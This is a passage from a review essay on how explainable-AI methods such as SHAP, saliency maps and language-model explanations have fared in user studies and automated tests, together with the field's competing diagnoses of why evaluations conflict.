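Placebos can also show that a benefit is smaller than it looks. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, and the workers had to pick the one that would be more accurate in New York. Each explanation was a bar chart of feature importance, produced by SHAP, by one of two simple linear models, or by a random number generator, which served as the placebo.

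On a dataset with several categorical features, workers who saw SHAP explanations were right 69.5% of the time, about nine points more often than workers who saw random bars (60.2%). Both groups beat the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many workers simply chose the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right answer in six of the ten examples. On a simpler dataset, where this strategy worked in five of ten examples, workers were right 52.6% of the time with SHAP and 49.5% with random bars, a difference of about three points. One of the linear models did better than SHAP on the simpler dataset but worse than random bars on the other.

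### Predicting what a model will do

Explanations might help people understand a model even if they don't improve a particular decision. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 online participants. They studied images with the model's answers, and most also saw heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers to new images without maps. Each condition used different people, which avoids the practice effect that weakened LIME's husky and wolf study. A placebo group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and did not depend on the model.

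In the first of three tasks, the model told huskies from wolves partly by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for a layperson to tell apart. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after the last of three training sessions.

| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
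|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Placebo | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves. The plain gradient was one of the weakest methods for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves. No method helped significantly with the foxes. Scores on a removal test did not predict which maps would help people, and the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful.

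Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show which regions of an image affect the model's output, but not which features in those regions matter. If a map highlights the ears of both species, a participant still doesn't know what about the ears matters. Maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which is consistent with this explanation. The evidence comes from only three datasets, but the explanation also fits the results for snow and grass, which are easy to name once a map highlights them.

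The lack of a link between faithfulness and usefulness is harder to interpret because the methods' maps also differed in sharpness and clutter. Baer and colleagues removed this problem in their time-series study by changing only the position of the highlight. The simulated AI sorted curves by whether a short section contained a peak or a valley. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted its answer correctly 69.0% of the time when the highlight fully matched that section, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

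At the two lowest levels of highlight correctness, nobody scored above 75%. When asked what pattern the AI used, 14 of 51 people with fully correct highlights named peaks or valleys, as did 17 of 51 with 85% correct highlights. Only 6 of 98 did so at the two lowest levels combined. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked how accurately they had answered only when the highlights were fully correct, so people with worse explanations could not reliably tell how little they had understood.

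Making attributions more correct can therefore improve understanding when everything else stays the same. But even with a perfect attribution, most people did not work out the rule, because the highlight showed them where to look and they still had to notice that the peak or valley mattered.

### Explanations that make answers easy to check

People often accept a model's wrong answers, which researchers call overreliance. Earlier studies had mostly found that explanations did not reduce it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argued that checking the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

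They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, in five studies with 731 people in total. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the proposed path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 participants, the drawn path made no difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. In later studies, overreliance fell further when the path was easier to check than a written list of directions, and it also fell when correct answers earned more money.

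Unlike most explanations in this history, the drawn path is a complete argument for the answer, and anyone can check it without knowing how the AI works. A bright patch on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the model, but a doctor must still interpret that part before confirming a diagnosis. The list of features in the fraud studies had the same limitation, which may be why it took up time without improving decisions.

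Other studies also found benefits when the added information bore directly on the task. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker with help from an optimization program. The explanations identified which settings were worth changing and gave promising ranges for them. People succeeded more often and needed fewer attempts, whether the explanation was a chart, a rule or a sentence.

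*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which people matched documents, a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Participants made worse decisions with highlights from popular explainers than with no highlights, although most who saw these highlights thought they helped. Participants did better when the software highlighted similar passages in the two documents. Those passages give information about the documents rather than the model, so the result is evidence for designing help around a task but not for explaining models.

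### Language models and wrong answers

Overreliance is a particular concern with language models because they can write persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight science and maths problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. Some saw R1's chain of thought or a summary of it. Others saw arguments written afterwards by a different model, either for the answer or both for and against it.

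| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers, right or wrong. The table doesn't support this for chains of thought, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about four answers and could easily be chance.

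False trust, the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also gives the opposite result. It was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other conditions. Arguments for and against gave the best result on this measure and on wrong answers accepted. They are worth testing in a larger study, but a difference of seven points is not enough to establish that they work.

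Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the actual chains of thought and the highest to the one-sided arguments, which came from a model that had played no part in producing the answers. An explanation can therefore make people feel they understand a process that it doesn't describe. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

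### Finding faults in a model

Developers often want an explanation to reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue, one that accompanies the right answer in the training data but would not elsewhere. The husky and wolf results are good evidence that heat maps can help with this. Participants learned from the heat maps that the background mattered, and comparisons with separate groups ruled out practice and simply seeing a picture as causes. But the researchers had chosen a cue that covers a visible area and has a familiar name.

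In 2022, Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 randomization tests, and colleagues examined the harder case in which the user doesn't know what cue to look for. They trained image models that verifiably relied on planted artifacts and checked whether three kinds of post hoc explanation, including attributions, would reveal this. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artifact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on an artifact.

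Despite these failures, explanations have contributed to some real discoveries. The best known is that a classifier recognized horses partly by a photographer's source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that heat maps had drawn attention to the tag. They then edited pictures to test its effect, which gave evidence that doesn't depend on the heat maps. The classifier no longer recognized a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it classified a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

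The model that told doctors from nurses by their faces and hairstyles is a similar case. Grad-CAM had helped to diagnose this fault, and the model improved after retraining on a balanced set of photographs, which makes the diagnosis credible. This check is less direct than pasting a tag onto a car, though, because retraining can change more than one thing about a model.

In both cases the cue occupied a limited part of the picture, and a person could recognize it and think of a reason why it might mislead the model. The researchers could also change the cue, or the data that contained it, and predict the result if their suspicion was right. Researchers can test blur in the same way, but it has no single place for a map to highlight. A developer who already suspects blur can sharpen the background and run the model again without an explainer.

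In the watermark experiments on cats and dogs, the maps highlighted the watermark about equally strongly whether it predicted the label or was useless as a clue. The horse map could likewise have looked the same if the classifier had ignored the tag, so the only way to find out whether the classifier used the tag was to remove it and to add it to other images.

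## Why the pattern recurs, and objections to it

Researchers have offered several reasons why explainers keep failing tests that early demonstrations suggested they would pass. Some blame the gap between methods and users' tasks, some the order in which the field works, and some its statistics. These diagnoses can all be partly right, but they account for different failures. Other researchers object that the pattern is less general, or less worrying, than Chaszczewicz suggests.

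### Methods without a task

Chaszczewicz suspects that the pattern recurs mainly because explanation methods aren't linked to the tasks people use them for. Surveys usually sort explainers by how they work, such as gradient-based or attention-based methods. A hospital can't tell from these categories which methods would help it debug a model or support a diagnosis. According to a 2022 survey of explainers for healthcare, the choice of method "still does not have a definite answer".

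Chaszczewicz proposes two remedies. The first is a mathematical guarantee about the task itself. Many existing guarantees concern something else, such as recovering the coefficients of a linear model, which is of little use to someone with a deep network. The second is to develop a method for one application and test it there, which is feasible, since nobody can test a general-purpose explainer on every possible task.

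The impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients is the best evidence for this diagnosis. Both methods have strong guarantees, but none of them covers whether raising an input would raise the output. A simple test designed to answer that question does have a guarantee for it.

The missing link explains contradictory evaluations less well. Guided Backpropagation ranked second on one removal test and last on another that used the same images and networks, and neither test involved a user's task. Results can also conflict when the task stays the same. The two fraud studies gave the same three analysts the same job but reached different conclusions about whether the model's score made the analysts more accurate. Chaszczewicz's second remedy therefore needs larger experiments than most researchers have run.

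### Methods before goals

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should have decided what explanations are for, and how to tell good ones from bad, before developing methods. To document this, the paper surveys 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

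| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Compares its work with existing methods | 74% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Defines explainability or interpretability mathematically | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The sample's 12% error rate matters little for a figure of 77%, but it is as large as the two lowest figures in the table. Those two figures were fairly similar across the conferences, which makes random error less likely, though a consistent misreading would also produce similar figures.

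The sample also covers more kinds of work than the criticism does. Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post hoc explanations, while half were mainly about models designed to be interpretable. A paper can state a clear goal without defining explainability mathematically, as Moshkovitz and colleagues accept, so the 11% figure doesn't mean that the other papers had no goal.

The survey shows that the field produces many methods and few studies with people, but not that this causes the failed tests. LIME, SHAP and GNNExplainer began with explicit mathematical objectives and attention heat maps did not, but all four had problems. A formal objective is evidently not enough, since GNNExplainer's objective made it treat evidence against a prediction as irrelevant. Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions based on the intended use, which might have exposed this problem earlier.

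Their example of a well-defined goal is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to an input that would change the output. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 50 points:

points = income in thousands + 2 × years in current job

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and three years in the job has 46 points. An income of 44,000 would have been enough, and so would five years in the job. Anyone who can run the model can verify both statements. But finding the "smallest" change still requires choosing how to weigh 4,000 in income against two more years in the job. A counterfactual explanation can also be accurate but useless, for example if the applicant would have to be younger.

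Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explainers in a recent project. Eighteen chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight did not evaluate whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what the respondents expected. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

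Twenty-four of the respondents worked in academia and only six in industry, and people who had found explainers useful may have been more likely to reply. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. That may be true, but none of the published survey questions covered why practitioners ignore them. Another nine respondents had used only models designed to be readable, whose explanations can hardly misstate the model. Three of these nine also did not know how to check explanation quality, so faithfulness is probably not the only difficulty.

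As a remedy, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat automated measures as hypotheses. Before rewarding explainers for stability, for instance, researchers would have to show that more stable explanations help people do a particular task better. The experiments with heat maps of huskies, leaves and foxes support this caution, since scores on a removal test did not predict which maps helped people. Moshkovitz and colleagues also offer a checklist of what papers should include: a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the goal, a real application, and an evaluation with people in that application.

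### Many measures and little context

*Unifying VXAI* counts more than 400 metrics in 41 groups. They come from 362 papers that introduced a metric or a variant of one, out of 866 read in full. Eighteen of the groups directly measure faithfulness. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

A simple calculation shows how easily researchers can end up measuring different things. If two teams each picked three of the 18 faithfulness groups at random, the chance that they would have none in common is

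C(15, 3) / C(18, 3) = 455 / 816 ≈ 56%

Real teams don't choose measures at random, and not every measure suits every kind of explanation, so their choices probably overlap more than random ones would. But two teams can use different versions of the same measure. The largest group of versions, which alters features according to the importance an explanation gives them, draws on 75 publications. For Llama-3.2, whether attention did better than chance depended on whether words were deleted or replaced. *Unifying VXAI* did not run the metrics against one another, so it shows how many alternatives there are but not how often their results conflict.

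Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, consider neglect of context one of the main reasons for inconsistent findings. They propose dividing an explainer into the calculation, the display, and the way people interact with it. Researchers would check each part separately and then test the whole system in the setting where people will use it.

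Saliency maps show why this could help, because the same scores can look very different depending on whether the software caps a few extreme values. If people learn nothing from a map, researchers who test only the whole system can't tell whether the scores or the display caused the failure. Checking the scores by computation and the display with people would show which one failed. The proposal does less to resolve conflicts between automated tests, since nobody looks at a display in those tests.

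### Explanations as summary statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to averages and p-values. An average reduces a dataset to one number, and an explainer reduces a model to a short list of numbers:

F(model, data distribution, input) = list of numbers

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient all have this form, but so does a model's error rate. The numbers become useful only when they have a clear connection to a question people ask, which Bordt and colleagues call an interpretation.

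Suppose four people each earn 20,000 and a fifth earns 120,000. Their mean income is 40,000 and their median income is 20,000. Both figures are correct, and statistics courses teach when to use each one. Attribution methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but they give different results. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all be measuring the same thing.

They contrast this with computability, meaning what a mechanical procedure can calculate. Several definitions of it from the 1930s looked different but turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured the intended idea. Attribution methods have diverged instead.

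This explains well why the gradient and gradient times input disagree, since each correctly measures something different. The same applies to the tests. Deleting important pixels and adding them to an empty image can both count as tests of faithfulness, but they measure different quantities. The gradient still has a clear interpretation, so disagreement doesn't mean that every attribution method lacks one.

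Bordt and colleagues describe another way to justify a measure, which is to list the properties any good measure must have and prove that only one measure has them all. SHAP's inventors had already argued this way, but such a proof helps only if the listed properties match the user's question.

### Evidence that fits several explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions at once without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this demonstration and traces many failures of explainers to weak statistical inference.

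The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate. Like the estimated effect of a drug, an explanation would need a margin of error and a comparison with alternatives, such as the explanations that the same method produces for randomized versions of the network. If B is the number of randomized networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 99 randomized networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. This test extends the randomization test for saliency maps to any method whose explanations researchers can score, and it replaces visual judgment with a statistical result.

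As a demonstration, the researchers trained classifiers to detect whether a film review was positive or negative from the internal activity of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of classifiers trained on 100 randomized versions of BERT. Classifiers that identified parts of speech did significantly better with the trained model than with the randomized versions, but only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it comes from the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers. This is also why sparse autoencoders found readable features in random models.

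According to the paper, a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. In its worked example, a system copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B. The output is 1 if either part is 1. The system could be explained as working through A, through B, or through both. The table shows which of these explanations pass a removal test and which correctly predict the output when someone sets one part to 1 while X is 0.

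| Explanation | Output survives when the rest is removed | Predicts the effect of setting A to 1 | Predicts the effect of setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three pass the removal test. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple. Researchers can identify the right explanation only by setting the parts separately, and in a large network they don't know in advance which changes will distinguish the explanations. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence.

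Of the proposed causes, redundancy explains the most about conflicts between automated tests, since it has made removal tests give misleading results on photographs, texts and graphs. The paper also argues that the statistical view of Bordt and colleagues is incomplete, because a claim that a component carries out some step is about what would happen if someone changed that component.

The proposal has limits. An explainer that returns noise can pass a randomization test, so beating randomized networks is worthwhile only if the score measures something relevant. The paper also acknowledges that the framework is not meant for studying what people understand. A heat map that highlights a fox's ears, for example, could be statistically sound and still leave people unable to tell what about the ears matters.

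### The objection that three cases prove no law

Chaszczewicz describes explainable AI in general as tending to follow the three stages, which goes further than three chosen cases allow.

LIME, SHAP, chain-of-thought and sparse autoencoders support the pattern, but they aren't a random sample, because they are popular and popular methods attract the most critics. They also fit the pattern unevenly, since LIME had serious tests from the start and later evaluations of sparse autoencoders largely agreed. A fair estimate of how common the pattern is would follow every explainer introduced in a given year. The 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed would be a good starting point. Many of the explainers in those papers may never have reached the second stage because no other researchers tested them.

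Chaszczewicz's practical advice doesn't depend on such a law. A bank deciding whether to trust SHAP for loan decisions needs evidence about how SHAP performs on loans. The history of other explainers is at most a reason to ask for that evidence.

### The objection that this is ordinary science

Most fields progress through demonstration, criticism and refinement. When many published findings in psychology did not replicate, researchers responded by using larger samples and registering their plans before collecting data. Failed tests of explainers might likewise be a sign that explainable-AI research is healthy.

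This is a good defence of the first two stages. Critics of the randomization tests and of ROAR, for example, identified real faults, and some proposed better versions. The third stage is harder to defend this way, because repeated tests in a maturing field should bring researchers closer to agreement.

Deep learning seems to offer a stronger defence, because researchers developed its methods before they had a theory of why the methods worked, and that theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning always had a clear measure of progress, since its predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks. Explainability research has no such measure, so they think new methods are more likely to add to the confusion than to resolve it.

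That answer is convincing for the field as a whole. Three-quarters of the papers in their survey compared their work with existing methods, so researchers do run comparisons, but they disagree about what to measure. Progress is easier to see on narrower questions. In several evaluations, simpler tools detected known concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and AT2 predicts the effect of deleting text better than averaged attention weights do. In both cases the researchers first chose a question with a checkable answer, as Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend.

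### Explanations for questioning models

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that much of the apparent crisis comes from expecting the wrong thing of explainers. They distinguish a "BLUE" research culture, which aims to help users trust a decision, understand it or exercise their legal rights, from a "RED" one, which aims to help developers explore a model, find its faults and fix them. They want more RED research, which uses explanations to question a model rather than to justify its output.

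On this view, disagreement between explainers is often harmless. Biecek and Samek call the search for one best method a fallacy, because different methods describe different aspects of a model. They compare explainers to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and can identify the animal only by combining what they feel. They also reject the demand that every new explainer be tested in a user study, since a tool for developers may never reach ordinary users.

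The horse classifier supports their case. The researchers then tested the photographer's tag with edited pictures, so a wrong heat map would have wasted some of their time but not led them to a false conclusion.

A map that fails to reveal a fault, as in Julius Adebayo's 2022 experiments with planted artifacts, is more dangerous, because a developer may stop looking. The elephant comparison also assumes that every explainer describes some part of the model. An explainer that returns the same map whatever the model has learned adds no information about the model, even when combined with other maps. Developers are also users, so Biecek and Samek's criterion that a good explainer brings a measurable benefit applies to debugging tools too. Here, that means testing whether the tool helps developers find more faults.

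They also answer Rudin's call to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions. They argue that this criticism applies to explanations used to justify a model, and that explanations used to look for faults are especially valuable when the stakes are high. They add that even a linear model or decision tree can be hard to follow with as few as ten parameters. These points are fair, but they support using explanations during development, not showing a patient a heat map as the reason for a diagnosis.

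### Explanations in medicine

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend the use of explanations by clinicians as well as developers. Giovanni Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research. They accept that explainers can be wrong and that people misuse them, but point out that every technology has failure modes. Researchers often misunderstand p-values, for instance, but that is no reason to abandon significance testing. Cinà and colleagues recommend training users and choosing simple, readable models where possible.

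The comparison with p-values is weaker than it looks because p-values have an agreed meaning. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, so a teacher can correct someone who misreads it. Teachers can't correct misreadings of a SHAP value in the same way until they agree on what a doctor may conclude from it.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the choice between clinical trials and explanations, since a model can have both. They are replying to critics who think trials are enough because doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation might show beforehand that a model relies on something clinically implausible. Cinà and colleagues add that medicine requires some understanding of its more complex tools, as shown by the rule that only specialists may operate X-ray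 machines. But a hospital that uses explanations to screen models would need to know how often the explainer is right, because a wrong explanation could lead it to reject a good model or accept a bad one.

Their argument is strongest for health records, where a highlighted item such as a glucose level has a clear meaning. With an X-ray, a doctor can't tell from a highlighted patch what the model recognized there. A doctor who sees that the model treated a worrying lab result as harmless has a specific reason to doubt its output for that patient, provided the explainer correctly reported how the model used the result.

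Cinà and colleagues don't think the field is mature enough for guidelines to require particular explainers. They suggest letting developers use any technique, as long as they argue for their choice. Chaszczewicz takes a similar position but would require solid evidence from the task before anyone used an explanation to justify a decision.
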